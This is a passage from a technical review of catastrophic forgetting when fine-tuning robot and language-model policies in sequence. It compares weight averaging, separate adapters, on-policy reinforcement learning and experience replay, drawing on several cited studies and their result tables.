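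The alternatives included ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA, freezing the language layers, and mixing in pretraining data. They scored 70–80% in the familiar setting, with partial credit for unfinished attempts, but only 30–50% on average in the altered scenes. In those scenes, RETAIN scored more than 60% on the plate task and nearly 80% on the whiteboard task, and it remained competitive in the familiar setting. It did as well as the base policy on old tasks.

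The tests used few attempts. If each altered scene had ten, the margin of error on a difference between 50% and 80% is about ±28 points. The whiteboard gain is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain, and the plate result is weaker. The 44 old tasks that Yadav and colleagues count are 44 attempts at 17 instructions, including cleaning a whiteboard and putting a plate in a rack. A moderate loss of old skills could have gone unnoticed.

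Stopping earlier doesn't fully explain the benefit on altered scenes, because the weights follow a curved path during fine-tuning and their average lies off that path. One explanation, which Yadav and colleagues take from work on image classifiers, is that training stops at the edge of a region of low loss and averaging moves the weights towards its centre. They say they don't fully understand the effect. The gain on altered scenes grew with the amount of pretraining data, so the effect depends on the base policy.

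The choice of α also matters. An equal mix usually worked best on the real robot, but in LIBERO the best mixes gave the fine-tuned policy 70–90% of the weight, and mixes too close to the base policy almost never succeeded at the new task. Averaging only the language layers worked about as well as averaging everything. Freezing those layers during fine-tuning did worse on the real robot, so it seems better to let them change and then undo part of the change.

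In the sequential version, each round of fine-tuning starts from the last merged weights. Yadav and colleagues used this method to teach one policy the plate task and then the whiteboard task, with α = 0.5 and a fifth of the training data drawn from the pretraining data. The resulting policy did better on both tasks, in familiar and altered scenes, than one fine-tuned sequentially on the same data mixture without merging.

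Two tasks are too few to show whether this would last. Each round starts from the merged weights, so averaging halves the new change but never shrinks earlier ones, and the policy can still drift away from the base. In the bowl-shaped approximation, suppose every round moves the weights equally far before averaging and the old loss is equally sensitive in every direction. Two averaged rounds then raise the old loss as much as one round without averaging if they move in the same direction, while it takes four if the directions are unrelated. Under these assumptions, merging would delay forgetting in a long sequence but not prevent it.

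### Frozen layers and separate modules

Fine-tuning can't change a frozen layer, but the policy can still forget if other shared layers keep training. In a VLA with frozen language layers, training the action expert on drawers can still change how the arm handles mugs. Freezing can also prevent the policy from learning the new task, as Chand and Villa Floran found with π0 and π0.5.

The only complete protection is to freeze everything the old tasks use and give each new task its own module. Julian and colleagues did this in simulation with a progressive network, which adds a whole new network for each task. A separate LoRA adapter for each task is much smaller, and Shuttleworth and colleagues see their results as a reason to keep adapters separate. Thinking Machines notes that one server can hold many adapters and use them at the same time. Its figures for Llama-3.1-8B imply about 44 million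 weights per adapter at rank 16. A hundred adapters would therefore add 4.4 billion weights, more than half the size of the base model, but training one would not affect the others.

The system must also select the right module. That is easy when the instruction is "open the drawer", but "put the mugs away" may require both the drawer module and the mug module within one attempt. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' Atari agents had to infer which game they were playing in order to use the weights reserved for it, and telling them which game it was improved their scores only modestly. But Atari games look very different from one another, so the inference may be harder for kitchen tasks that look alike.

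Separate modules also keep old tasks from benefiting from later training. If drawer practice teaches the arm a steadier grip, that improvement stays in the drawer module, and the mug module performs as before. A new module can start from a copy of an old one or use its features, so later tasks may still benefit from earlier ones. For an old task to benefit from a later one, the engineer has to retrain the old module or let some shared weights change, and both bring back the risk of forgetting.

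## Why training on the policy's own attempts often forgets less

Penalties, adapters and averaging all restrict how fine-tuning can change the weights. Even without these restrictions, a policy that learns from its own attempts usually forgets less than one that learns from recorded actions or answers. Researchers agree on this but not on why it happens or how far the protection extends.

### What each kind of update reinforces

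Supervised fine-tuning lowers the loss

$$L_\text{supervised} = -\underset{\text{recorded }(x,\,y)}{\text{average}}\; \log \pi(y\mid x)$$

where x is the observation and y is the recorded action or answer. Policy-gradient methods, the usual form of on-policy reinforcement learning, lower

$$L_\text{policy gradient} = -\underset{y\text{ sampled from }\pi}{\text{average}}\; A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y\mid x)$$

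The advantage, A, is how much better an attempt scores than the policy usually does on that problem. In GRPO, the group-based method described earlier, A is the attempt's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the kitchen arm can pull the drawer from above, from the side or from below, and only pulling from above fails. The demonstrator always pulls from below, which the base policy almost never does. The last two columns show how much one update raises or lowers each action's score on average, with the reward minus the overall success rate as the advantage.

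| Pull | Works | Base policy | Supervised push | Policy-gradient push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From above | No | 60% | −0.60 | −0.240 |
| From the side | Yes | 39% | −0.39 | +0.234 |
| From below | Yes | 1% | +0.99 | +0.006 |

Supervised training pushes hardest towards the pull from below, which the policy was least likely to try, and makes the side pull less likely, even though it already worked. The policy gradient mostly moves probability from the failing pull to the side pull. The base policy pulled from below with probability 0.01, so if supervised training ends with the arm always doing so, KL(new‖base) is log(1/0.01), or 4.6. The two working pulls together had probability 0.40, so if the arm instead uses only those two, in their old proportions, the divergence is log(1/0.40), or 0.92.

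### Forgetting and distance from the base policy

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that this distance determines forgetting. They trained a 3-billion-weight language model on maths, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a 7-billion-weight VLA on picking up a can in simulation. The supervised data for maths and chemistry came from other language models, and the robot demonstrations came from an older robot policy. They trained dozens of language models with different settings to compare reinforcement learning with supervised training at equal success on the new task. Reinforcement learning, which they ran without a KL penalty, left scores on unrelated tests nearly unchanged, while supervised training lowered them, most sharply for maths.

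They needed hundreds of runs to find out what predicts forgetting, so they used a small image classifier. They first trained it on 500 images of digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned it only on the digits. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd one, so many different policies could score 100%. In one supervised version, every even digit had the label 0 and every odd digit the label 1. In the reinforcement learning version, the network could learn to give any correct labels.

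Across methods and settings, forgetting on the clothing task followed a single quadratic curve as a function of KL(base‖new) on the digits (R² = 0.96). KL(new‖base) predicted forgetting nearly as well (R² = 0.93). The size of the weight changes was a much worse predictor, even when the changes were weighted by Fisher information from the old task, as in elastic weight consolidation (R² = 0.58). In the language models, the R² for KL(base‖new) was 0.71.

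The best evidence that staying close to the base network reduces forgetting comes from a test with supervised data. For each digit, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which distribution over correct labels was closest to the base network's output distribution, then trained a network on labels drawn from it. That network forgot less than the ones trained by reinforcement learning. So training on recorded data can preserve old skills very well if the data resemble what the policy would have done anyway.

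The small setting probably makes the KL measure look like a better predictor of forgetting than it is, though. Digits and clothing share ten output units, so a network that learns to answer 0 or 1 for every digit can easily start giving those answers for shirts. Old and new tasks in a large policy may have much less in common.

Unlike supervised training, reinforcement learning also uses failed attempts, by making them less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the effect of this separately from the effect of training on the policy's own attempts, using the chemistry task. A method that trained only on the policy's own correct answers forgot about as little as GRPO. A method that used recorded answers, including wrong ones to avoid, forgot about as much as ordinary supervised training. Learning from failures therefore does not explain why GRPO forgot less.

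They also prove that the policy gradient converges to the always-successful policy with the smallest KL(new‖base). The proof treats training as a repeated cycle of sampling attempts from the policy, discarding the failures and fitting the policy to the successes. Discarding the failures gives exactly the nearest distribution that always succeeds, which is the 0.92 solution in the drawer example. But the convergence result requires a simple family of policies and almost exact fitting in every cycle, and neural networks don't meet the first condition.

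### Selective updates or fresh data

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, propose a different explanation. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model that answers questions about images on seven tasks in sequence. By the end, scores had fallen from each task's best by an average of 10.4 points with supervised training and 2.3 points with GRPO. On a general test of university-level questions, supervised training lowered the model's score from 52.1% to 40.1%, while GRPO raised it to 54.2%.

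One explanation is that reinforcement learning updates the model selectively, because problems that the model always or never solves contribute no gradient. Supervised training keeps adjusting the model towards the recorded answer, even if the model already produces that answer reliably or can't produce it at all.

Their results give this only limited support. When they removed problems that the model couldn't solve at the start, forgetting nearly doubled, from 2.3 to 4.5 points, although those problems should have contributed almost nothing. Supervised training also used a learning rate ten times as high, which weakens the comparison. On one medical task, GRPO learned much less, reaching 41.3% while supervised training reached 62.2%, so it had moved less far from the base model.

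*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to fresh data. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights on following instructions, general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles, and measured the average drop on other tasks. For the largest Llama, supervised training on the puzzles raised puzzle accuracy by 25.5 points and lowered the other scores by an average of 36.4 points. GRPO raised puzzle accuracy by 60.4 points and left the other scores about half a point higher on average. Removing the KL penalty made little difference except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Lai and colleagues also found that their model kept its performance on the seven tasks without the penalty, although training became unstable and had to be restarted from earlier checkpoints several times.

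Chen and colleagues tested supervised training on the model's own answers. They sampled five answers to each problem from the original model, kept the correct ones, and trained on those for two passes. The model still forgot badly. When they instead sampled new answers at the start of each pass, it forgot little or nothing and was at least as accurate as with supervised training on another model's answers.

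This is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the distribution of the data matters. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that correct answers sampled from the base model come from the distribution nearest to the base model that always succeeds, so training on them should preserve old skills about as well as anything could. The likely reason it didn't is that a few fixed answers represent a distribution poorly. The model can keep raising the probability of those particular answers, as in the overfitting described earlier, and end up far from its starting point.

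Fresh sampling prevents this automatically. If a policy already succeeds every time and trains on new samples of its own behaviour, updates raise the probability of a 97.5% likely action slightly many times and lower it sharply a few times, and these changes cancel on average. With a fixed sample, they cancel only until the weights change. The selective updates that Lai and colleagues describe therefore result partly from fresh data, so the two competing explanations are closer than they appear.

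Chen and colleagues also question whether KL predicts forgetting in general. Across their two smallest models, the correlation between KL(base‖new) and the drop on other tasks was 0.52. In the smaller Qwen, reinforcement learning on the puzzles produced a KL of 34.9 and a drop of 0.9 points, whereas supervised training on the model's own MMLU answers produced a KL of 3.0 and a drop of 14.0 points. Differences in answer length between tasks may explain part of this mismatch, but the mismatch still means that no single KL value is safe in all cases.

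### Reinforcement learning on robot policies

The most encouraging results for robots come from Hu and colleagues, who trained VLAs by reinforcement learning on one simulated task after another. They first trained their main policy, the 7-billion-weight OpenVLA-OFT, on a few demonstrations so that it would succeed some of the time, then used GRPO with rank-32 LoRA and no KL penalty. On LIBERO-Spatial, they trained the policy on five tasks, with 10,240 attempts at each, and tested it on all ten.

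They compared plain sequential fine-tuning with six methods meant to reduce forgetting, and with training on all five tasks at once. The results are percentages averaged over three runs. NBT here compares each task's score right after training on that task with its final score only, and leaves out the last task.

| LIBERO-Spatial | Success at the end | NBT | Success on untrained tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
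| Base policy | 56.9 | – | 51.5 |
| Plain sequential fine-tuning | 81.2 | 0.3 | 57.1 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 66.1 | 0.7 | 52.6 |
| Replaying expert demonstrations | 80.2 | 0.6 | 49.2 |
| Replaying the policy's earlier outputs | 73.4 | 4.7 | 55.2 |
| Separate adapter for each task | 79.6 | 0.0 | 51.5 |
| Lower learning rate outside the action layers | 69.9 | −0.6 | 56.1 |
| Averaging weights after each task | 66.0 | 2.9 | 53.7 |
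| All tasks at once | 85.8 | – | 51.2 |

Because there was so little forgetting to prevent, most of the protective methods only hindered learning. Elastic weight consolidation and weight averaging each lowered final success by about 15 points. Training on all tasks at once did better than plain sequential fine-tuning, but Hu and colleagues closed the gap by doubling the number of attempts at the weakest task.

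Their results also allow an estimate of the continual-learning penalty, which they don't report. On LIBERO-Spatial, single-step fine-tuning, which trains a separate adapter for each task from the base policy, averaged 79.6%. The sequential policy averaged 81.4% when each task was measured right after training on it (its final average plus four-fifths of its NBT). The penalty is about −2 points, so sequential training did slightly better. The same calculation gives about −2 on LIBERO-Object and +1 on LIBERO-Long. These estimates are close to zero given the variation between runs, and much more precise than Julian and colleagues' estimate from real grasps.

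Plain sequential fine-tuning ended at 93.2% on LIBERO-Object, with an NBT of 1.0, and at 89.8% on LIBERO-Long, with an NBT of −2.4. NBT also stayed below 2 when the researchers changed the task order, camera, lighting or robot position, and when they used two other VLAs in other simulators. In a longer run, one policy learned 30 tasks from the three LIBERO suites in sequence and retained most of its success on them.

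These are favourable conditions. The LIBERO-Spatial tasks differ only in the bowl's location. Hu and colleagues also chose tasks that the base policy could already complete some of the time, since GRPO needs some successes to learn from. Attempts are also faster to collect in simulation. At Julian and colleagues' pace of 100 an hour, a real robot would need more than four days per task to make 10,240 attempts.

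### Removing one ingredient at a time

Hu and colleagues attribute the low forgetting to the combination of on-policy data, LoRA and a large pretrained policy. They repeated the LIBERO-Spatial sequence with one of the three removed each time. The second column is calculated from their final averages and NBT, as before.

| | Success at the end | Success right after each task | NBT | Success on untrained tasks |
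|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 81.2 | 81.4 | 0.3 | 57.1 |
| Supervised training instead | 29.9 | 92.9 | 78.7 | 1.1 |
| Without LoRA | 7.3 | 40.0 | 40.9 | 0.0 |
| 12-million-weight policy | 13.1 | 22.2 | 11.4 | 0.0 |

With supervised training, the policy learned each new task better than with reinforcement learning, but then forgot nearly all of what it had learned. Each demonstration gave the policy far more information than the success or failure of a single attempt, but the demonstrated movements did not have to resemble what the policy already did.

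The small policy had little left to forget, so its NBT of 11.4 doesn't show that it was stable. Right after training on a task, it averaged only 22% success. It had started with 66.8% success on the five tasks, more than the large policy, but by the time each later task came up for training, success on that task had dropped by an average of 63.4 points. NBT misses this drop because it measures only what is lost after training on a task ends.

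The policy without LoRA also lost most of its skill on tasks it had not yet been trained on. But the difference between the policies with and without LoRA may be due more to the learning rate than to LoRA. Hu and colleagues used the same rate, 2×10⁻⁵, for both. Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best at about ten times the learning rate that suits full fine-tuning, so Hu and colleagues' rate was probably too high for full fine-tuning. Lai and colleagues trained all the weights of their model by reinforcement learning at a twentieth of that rate, with little forgetting.

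Measurements of the weight changes support the same conclusion. The effective rank is roughly the number of directions in which a weight matrix changed, and the nuclear norm measures the total size of the change.

| | Effective rank, average | Variation between layers (standard deviation) | Nuclear norm | NBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32 | 27.5 | 5.7 | 0.48 | 0.3 |
| LoRA, rank 512 | 303.4 | 89.3 | 0.42 | 0.6 |
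| All weights | 324.7 | 465.0 | 4.31 | 40.9 |

At rank 512, LoRA changed the weights in almost as many directions as full fine-tuning did, and still forgot almost nothing. Low rank itself therefore doesn't explain why LoRA forgets less. Hu and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning causes forgetting by changing a few layers in very many directions. A simpler possibility is that it changed the weights about ten times as much as LoRA did. Hu and colleagues didn't try full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate, which would help decide between these explanations.

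For the size of the policy, they measured what they call Fisher energy. If g is the gradient of the new task and $f_i$ is the Fisher information of weight i on the pretraining tasks,

$$E_F = \frac{\sum_i f_i\, g_i^2}{\sum_i g_i^2}$$

This is the average sensitivity of the old skills to the weights that training on the new task would change. It was 0.02 in the large policy and 0.16 in the small one, which fits the idea that a large network can learn more without disturbing its existing skills. However, the researchers divided all the Fisher values in each network by the largest one in that network. A single extremely sensitive weight among billions would make the large policy's energy look low, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable.

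They also argue that random directions in high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so gradients from different tasks rarely conflict. The typical cosine between two random directions is 1 divided by the square root of the number of weights. Even for the small policy, with 12 million weights, this is only 0.0003, so if gradients behaved like random directions, that policy wouldn't have forgotten anything either. Pretraining on many related tasks seems a likelier source of the protection than the number of weights alone, but the experiment changed both, so their effects can't be separated.

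### Newer tasks on which reinforcement learning forgets

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that earlier studies tested reinforcement learning on tasks that were too easy to retain. The image questions that Lai and colleagues used were two to seven years older than the model, so its pretraining data may have included similar material. Luo and colleagues assembled a sequence of five tasks published between May and October 2025, on medical images, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts. They chose tasks on which the base models scored poorly and assigned relatively low probability to the correct answers.

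They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion weights on the sequence. The table gives results for the 4-billion-weight model, in percent. GSPO is a variant of GRPO, and CPO is their proposed remedy. NBT is calculated from their averages using Hu and colleagues' definition. The last column gives the average score on eleven general tests, on which the base model averaged 59.5.

| | Right after each task | At the end | NBT | General tests |
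|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 62.8 | 40.3 | 28.1 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 13.6 | 53.1 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 8.2 | – |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 17.7 | 50.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 3.0 | 64.3 |

An NBT of 14 to 18 is substantial forgetting, and general abilities declined too. Reinforcement learning still caused only about half as much forgetting as supervised training, so these results are consistent with the claim that it causes less forgetting, although they contradict the claim that it causes none.

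Luo and colleagues blame the usual KL penalty for being measured in the wrong place. GRPO's penalty restrains the policy on inputs from the new task, whereas forgetting is a change of behaviour on old ones. They prove that

$$|\text{change in old-task reward}| \;\le\; B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\overline{\text{KL}}(\text{old}\,\|\,\text{new})}$$

Here B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and the KL is an average per token over old-task questions and the old policy's own partial answers. The bound holds because the change in average reward can't exceed B times the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to any set of answers. By Pinsker's inequality, that difference is at most the square root of half the KL between whole answers, which is H times the average per token.

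The bound is a reason to measure KL on old tasks, but it is too loose to use as a guarantee. With rewards from 0 to 1 and answers of up to 200 tokens, ruling out a loss of more than 10 points requires an average KL of at most 0.0001 per token. At 0.02 per token, the bound exceeds 1, which is already the largest possible loss. A large KL also doesn't imply forgetting, since a policy can change its wording a great deal and still give correct answers.

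The penalty on new-task inputs did reduce NBT, from 13.6 to 8.2 in this model and from 14.5 to 8.1 in the 2-billion-weight one. In the smaller model, it did so by making the policy learn less, and final accuracy dropped from 44.3% to 42.3%. Luo and colleagues go too far when they write that the penalty fails to mitigate forgetting, but they are right that it wasn't a reliable improvement.

### Protecting the weights that moved most

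CPO (continual policy optimisation) is designed to limit drift on old tasks without storing any old data. It starts from the same second-order approximation as elastic weight consolidation, but does not compute the Fisher information. After each task, it marks the weights in each matrix that moved furthest, on the theory that reinforcement learning moves sensitive weights more. The marked set grows with every task. During later training, CPO adds a penalty proportional to the absolute distance each marked weight moves from its value at the end of the previous task.

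In the 8-billion-weight model, CPO reduced NBT to 2.2, compared with 11.9 for GRPO and 17.3 for GSPO. In the 2-billion-weight model, it hardly reduced forgetting, with an NBT of 14.4, about the same as GRPO's. It still had the highest final accuracy of any method at that size because it learned more. In the 4-billion-weight model, more than half of CPO's advantage over GSPO in final accuracy came from the navigation task, where CPO scored 73.7% and GSPO scored 43.2%.

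The choice of weights clearly mattered. Protecting a random set of the same size left final accuracy at 56.2%, almost the same as GSPO's. The form of the penalty mattered nearly as much, since accuracy was 57.4% with squared instead of absolute distances, compared with 67.3% for CPO. This is odd because the theory behind the method leads to a squared penalty. Luo and colleagues explain that a squared penalty lets many protected weights move slightly, and that these movements add up. They may be right, but CPO's success is still only weak evidence for the Fisher argument that inspired it.

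### What separates the studies

The results conflict less given how far each policy had to move. Hu and colleagues' main policy started with 57% success on LIBERO-Spatial and had to become more reliable at movements it already made. The 4-billion-weight model in Luo and colleagues' study started at 21% on navigation, and its five tasks required quite different kinds of reasoning. On-policy training shifts probability gradually, starting from actions the policy already takes, but over thousands of updates these shifts can still add up to a large change. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning preserved the old behaviour when the new target was near and began to forget it as the target moved further away.

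A low starting score doesn't always lead to forgetting. The VLA π0 began at 19% on kitchen tasks in one of Hu and colleagues' other simulators and forgot nothing, but it also improved by only 11 points. How much training changes a policy probably matters more than its starting score. No study has trained the same policy with the same settings on both near and distant tasks, so the age of the tasks, their variety and the learning rate could also be causes. Training on its own games also didn't prevent the NetHack policy from losing nearly 90% of its score.

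Readers comparing these studies also have to check which KL each one means:

- Shenfeld and colleagues predict forgetting from KL(base‖new) on new-task inputs, but their theorem concerns KL(new‖base).
- Hu and colleagues cite that prediction but write the divergence as KL(new‖base). Both groups call their version "forward".
- Chen and colleagues explain the training methods by the divergence from an ideal target policy. Supervised training minimises KL(target‖new) and reinforcement learning minimises KL(new‖target).
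- Luo and colleagues use KL(old‖new) on old-task inputs, where "old" is the policy at the end of the earlier task.

The two directions of KL divergence can give very different values. As the kitchen arm's probability of trying the failing pull from above falls to zero, KL(new‖base) approaches 0.92, but KL(base‖new) grows without limit, because the base policy often did something the new one never does. Among policies that always succeed, the one that keeps the base policy's proportions between the working pulls is still the closest to the base policy in both directions. That may be why both directions predicted forgetting well in the digit experiment.

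The choice of inputs for computing KL is more important for an engineer. KL on drawer images needs no old data and can show that the policy is changing quickly, but only KL on mug images measures how the policy has changed on the mug task. Computing it requires stored mug observations and a copy of the old policy, but no robot time.

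## Replaying old data, and how pretraining changes the amount needed

An engineer who keeps old mug images can use them to measure how far the policy has drifted. If the engineer also kept the matching movements, the policy can train on the old images and movements while it learns the drawer task, a method called experience replay. Julian and colleagues used it for grasping, drawing half of their training examples from 608,000 old grasps. In later studies of large pretrained policies, replaying far less old data, sometimes only a hundred camera frames per task, still prevented much of the forgetting.

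### How replay works

After each task, the engineer copies a sample of its training data into a buffer. In later rounds, some of the training examples come from the buffer and the rest from the new task. If a fraction f comes from the buffer, training on average lowers

$$L = (1-f)\,L_\text{new} + f\,L_\text{buffer}$$

The loss now includes a term for mugs, so an update that ruins the mug behaviour is no longer free.

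Buffer size is the number of different old examples the engineer keeps, and replay frequency, f, is how often training uses them. If the mug task has 10,000 frames, a 2% buffer holds 200 of them. With a batch size of 32 and f at 0.5, 20,000 updates use each stored frame 1,600 times. Lowering f to 0.1 reduces that to 320 times, but the policy still trains on the same 200 frames.

The engineer must also choose what to store and how often to replay it. Huihan Liu and colleagues kept 1,000 random frames per task, about 20% of the data, and drew half of the training examples from these frames. Zhu and colleagues stored whole recordings in a buffer of fixed total size, so each task's share shrank as tasks accumulated. They drew one batch in five from the buffer and lengthened training so the new task still got its usual 4,000 updates.

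Single frames seem safer to replay than whole recordings. *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed set of whole recordings with single frames resampled for every new task. Average forgetting was similar, but its variance across tasks and task orders was 36% lower with single frames. Scattered frames cover more situations than a few whole recordings.

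### Why more frequent replay can't replace a bigger buffer

Adding a third weight to the earlier two-weight example shows the difference. The old task has two inputs, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), both with target 2, and weights of (1, 1, 1) fit them. The new task has the input (1, 0, 0), also with target 2. Without replay, training ends at (2, 1, 1), and the policy predicts 3 for both old inputs.

If the buffer holds the first old input, training ends with weights (2, 0, 1). The first old prediction is right again, but the second is still 3, because no training example involves the third weight. Replaying the stored input more often changes how quickly training converges, but not the final weights. Storing both old inputs brings the weights to (2, 0, 0), which fits all the examples.

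Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Beyond Expert Replay*. If the training data never pair an old instruction with certain images, two policies that differ only on those pairs have the same training loss, however often the stored examples are replayed. The policy may still generalise correctly to the missing pairs, but replay doesn't directly train it to.

They tested this on LIBERO-Goal with a policy built from a vision-language model that had no robot pretraining. With 100 stored frames per task and half of each batch drawn from the buffer, the policy had a 44.0% success rate after learning all ten tasks. Raising the buffer's share to two-thirds gave 42.0%. Storing 500 frames per task gave 69.2%, but they ran this only once. They also compared the policy's outputs before and after it learned a new task. The outputs changed 22 times as much on unstored frames as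 on stored frames in one run, and 68 times as much in another, although both sets of frames came from the same recordings.

When the policy forgot a task, it carried out a different one instead, without becoming clumsy. In two runs, it initially put a bowl on the stove in 43 and 39 of 50 attempts. After learning to put the bowl on a cabinet, it responded to the stove instruction by putting the bowl on the cabinet in 47 and 49 of 50. Similarly, a real robot initially put an orange on a cutting board in 90% of attempts. After it learned to put the orange in a bowl, that fell to 20%, and it moved towards the bowl in 12 of 20 attempts.

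Their remedy adds training on the missing pairs. Before each round, they freeze a copy of the policy, then train the new policy to match the copy's outputs on images from the new task paired with old instructions. With the same 100 stored frames, this raised final success from 53% to 72% for the policy above, averaged over three LIBERO suites, and from 82% to 89% and from 72% to 93% for two other policies. On the real robot, success with the cutting board rose from 4 of 20 attempts to 19. Each update took about 1.7 times as long. The frozen policy's outputs may also be wrong or meaningless when the new scene lacks the objects the old instruction mentions.

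Some stored frames matter much more than others. Du and colleagues looked at 80 combinations of an old task and a new one in LIBERO-Goal. In the worst five, success on the old task fell by an average of 20 points, while in the other 75 it rose by 0.1. The damage occurred where the tasks looked alike but required different movements. The researchers find the critical old frames in three steps:

1. They select the new-task frames that the policy represents in much the same way as old ones.
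2. From these, they keep the frames where the policy's own movement differs most from the demonstrator's.
3. They look up the old frames most similar to those.

Barring the most critical 10% of old frames from the buffer increased forgetting more than 4.5-fold. Reserving a tenth of a small buffer for critical frames cut forgetting on the most conflicting pairs by 63%, but it clearly improved the overall average only on LIBERO-Goal. The method searches the old data again for each new task, so the policy trains on less old data but the engineer has to keep just as much.

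### How much old data pretrained policies need

Huihan Liu and colleagues varied the replay buffer size for two VLAs and three small policies without robot pretraining. Without replay, the VLAs forgot severely. On LIBERO-Object, NBT was 0.696 for π0 and 0.752 for GR00T N1.5. With elastic weight consolidation, NBT was 0.608 and 0.766, respectively. With a 20% replay buffer, NBT was close to zero for both.

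The first three columns of the table give the average NBT over LIBERO-Spatial, LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Goal. The last two give results for LIBERO-Long, whose tasks are more varied. Dividing NBT by the average success rate gives a rough estimate of the share of success lost.

| | 0.2% buffer | 2% buffer | 20% buffer | LIBERO-Long, 2% buffer | Share of success lost on LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
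| π0 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 39% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 61% |
| Small diffusion policy | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 96% |
| Small transformer | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 95% |
| Small vision transformer | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 95% |

With the 2% buffer (100 frames per task), the VLAs forgot about a quarter to two-fifths as much as the small policies on the first three suites. With ten frames per task, every policy forgot most of what it had learned. Whether a 2% buffer is enough also depends on the tasks. On LIBERO-Long, GR00T lost about 61% of its success with that buffer. Its NBT there was worse than that of two small policies only because those policies had little success to lose.

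The VLAs differ from the small policies in more than pretraining. They are over a hundred times larger, and the researchers updated only part of each VLA but nearly all of each small policy. In π0, they trained the language and action layers with LoRA, and in GR00T, they trained only the action layers. To isolate the effect of pretraining, they compared three versions of π0: one with the usual pretraining on images, text and robot demonstrations, one pretrained only on images and text, and one that started from random weights. With a 20% buffer, the averages over the same three suites were as follows.

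| | Success | NBT |
|---|---|---|
| π0, full pretraining | 0.863 | −0.03 |
| π0, images and text only | 0.899 | 0.02 |
| π0, no pretraining | 0.655 | −0.04 |
| Small transformer | 0.678 | 0.19 |

With this much old data, pretraining made π0 better at the tasks but did not reduce forgetting, because even the version with random starting weights didn't forget. The model's size may explain this, since NBT among versions without pretraining fell from 0.11 in the smallest to −0.05 in the largest. Replay could also have lowered NBT by giving the policy extra practice. A policy that has only half learned a task can keep improving at it in later rounds, which hides forgetting.

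Pretraining matters more when there is less old data. All three versions forgot when the buffer held ten frames per task, but on LIBERO-Object the fully pretrained one forgot less and kept part of its skill on several tasks. Pretraining on robot data seems to help in particular. In Ziyang Chen and colleagues' tests with 100 frames per task, NBT was 0.33 to 0.45 for the policy without robot pretraining and 0.10 to 0.17 for π0.5, which was pretrained on robot data. But OpenVLA-OFT, which also starts from a robot-pretrained model, had an NBT of 0.38 on LIBERO-Goal. It trained at ten times π0.5's learning rate, so pretraining is not the only difference between the policies.

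Coverage may explain why pretraining reduces the amount of old data needed. A pretrained policy already represents a mug in much the same way from different angles and in different lighting, so one stored frame probably constrains its behaviour on many similar images. A small policy may need an example of each.

More pretraining can also make forgetting worse if it uses up the network's capacity. Marek, Cho and colleagues (*Forgetting in Language Models*, 2026) pretrained 6-million-weight models mostly on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a KL penalty to preserve the old predictions. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. Among models with equal pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less. The VLAs evidently had enough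 capacity for ten LIBERO tasks, but Huihan Liu and colleagues tested them only on LIBERO, so the effect on their other abilities is unknown.

### Replay on real robots

Besides the five single-arm tasks described earlier, Zhu and colleagues taught π0.5 a separate sequence of five two-arm tasks, such as folding a T-shirt. Scores again run from 0 to 100. "Gain" is the policy's score on a new task right after training on it, minus the score of a policy fine-tuned on that task alone, averaged over the new tasks.

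| | Single-arm: final score | BWT | Gain | Two-arm: final score | BWT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, no replay | 31.4 | −81.0 | +11.6 | 38.3 | −68.6 | +6.4 |
| Sequential, with replay | 97.2 | +1.5 | +11.4 | 97.2 | +1.9 | +9.6 |
| All tasks at once | 82.6 | – | – | 83.2 | – | – |
| Separate policy per task | 86.9 | – | – | 88.0 | – | – |

Without replay, the policy forgot severely but had no continual-learning penalty. Replay eliminated the forgetting and kept nearly all of the gain.

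Replay also beat training on all tasks at once for the same total number of updates. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between the tasks' gradients. On the single-arm tasks, the difference comes almost entirely from the button-pressing task, where joint training scored 33.3. The other four tasks averaged 94.9 with joint training and 96.5 with replay. Replay did better on all five two-arm tasks. Each result comes from one training run, so repeating the experiment could change the ranking.

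They then varied the buffer size and the replay frequency separately, starting from a 20% buffer and a frequency of 20%.

| Buffer size | BWT | Replay frequency | BWT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | −9.0 | 5% | −21.1 |
| 2% | +0.3 | 10% | −8.8 |
| 20% | +1.5 | 20% | +1.5 |
| – | – | 50% | +8.7 |

These percentages aren't comparable with those in the LIBERO experiments, because here all the old tasks share one buffer. With 500 recordings per single-arm task, the 20% buffer holds 25 recordings of each earlier task during the fifth round. The 2% buffer holds two of each, and the smallest holds one. Remarkably, one recording per task was enough to limit the average loss to 9 points, but a ten-second recording at 30 frames a second has 300 frames, more than the 100 per task in the 2% LIBERO buffer.

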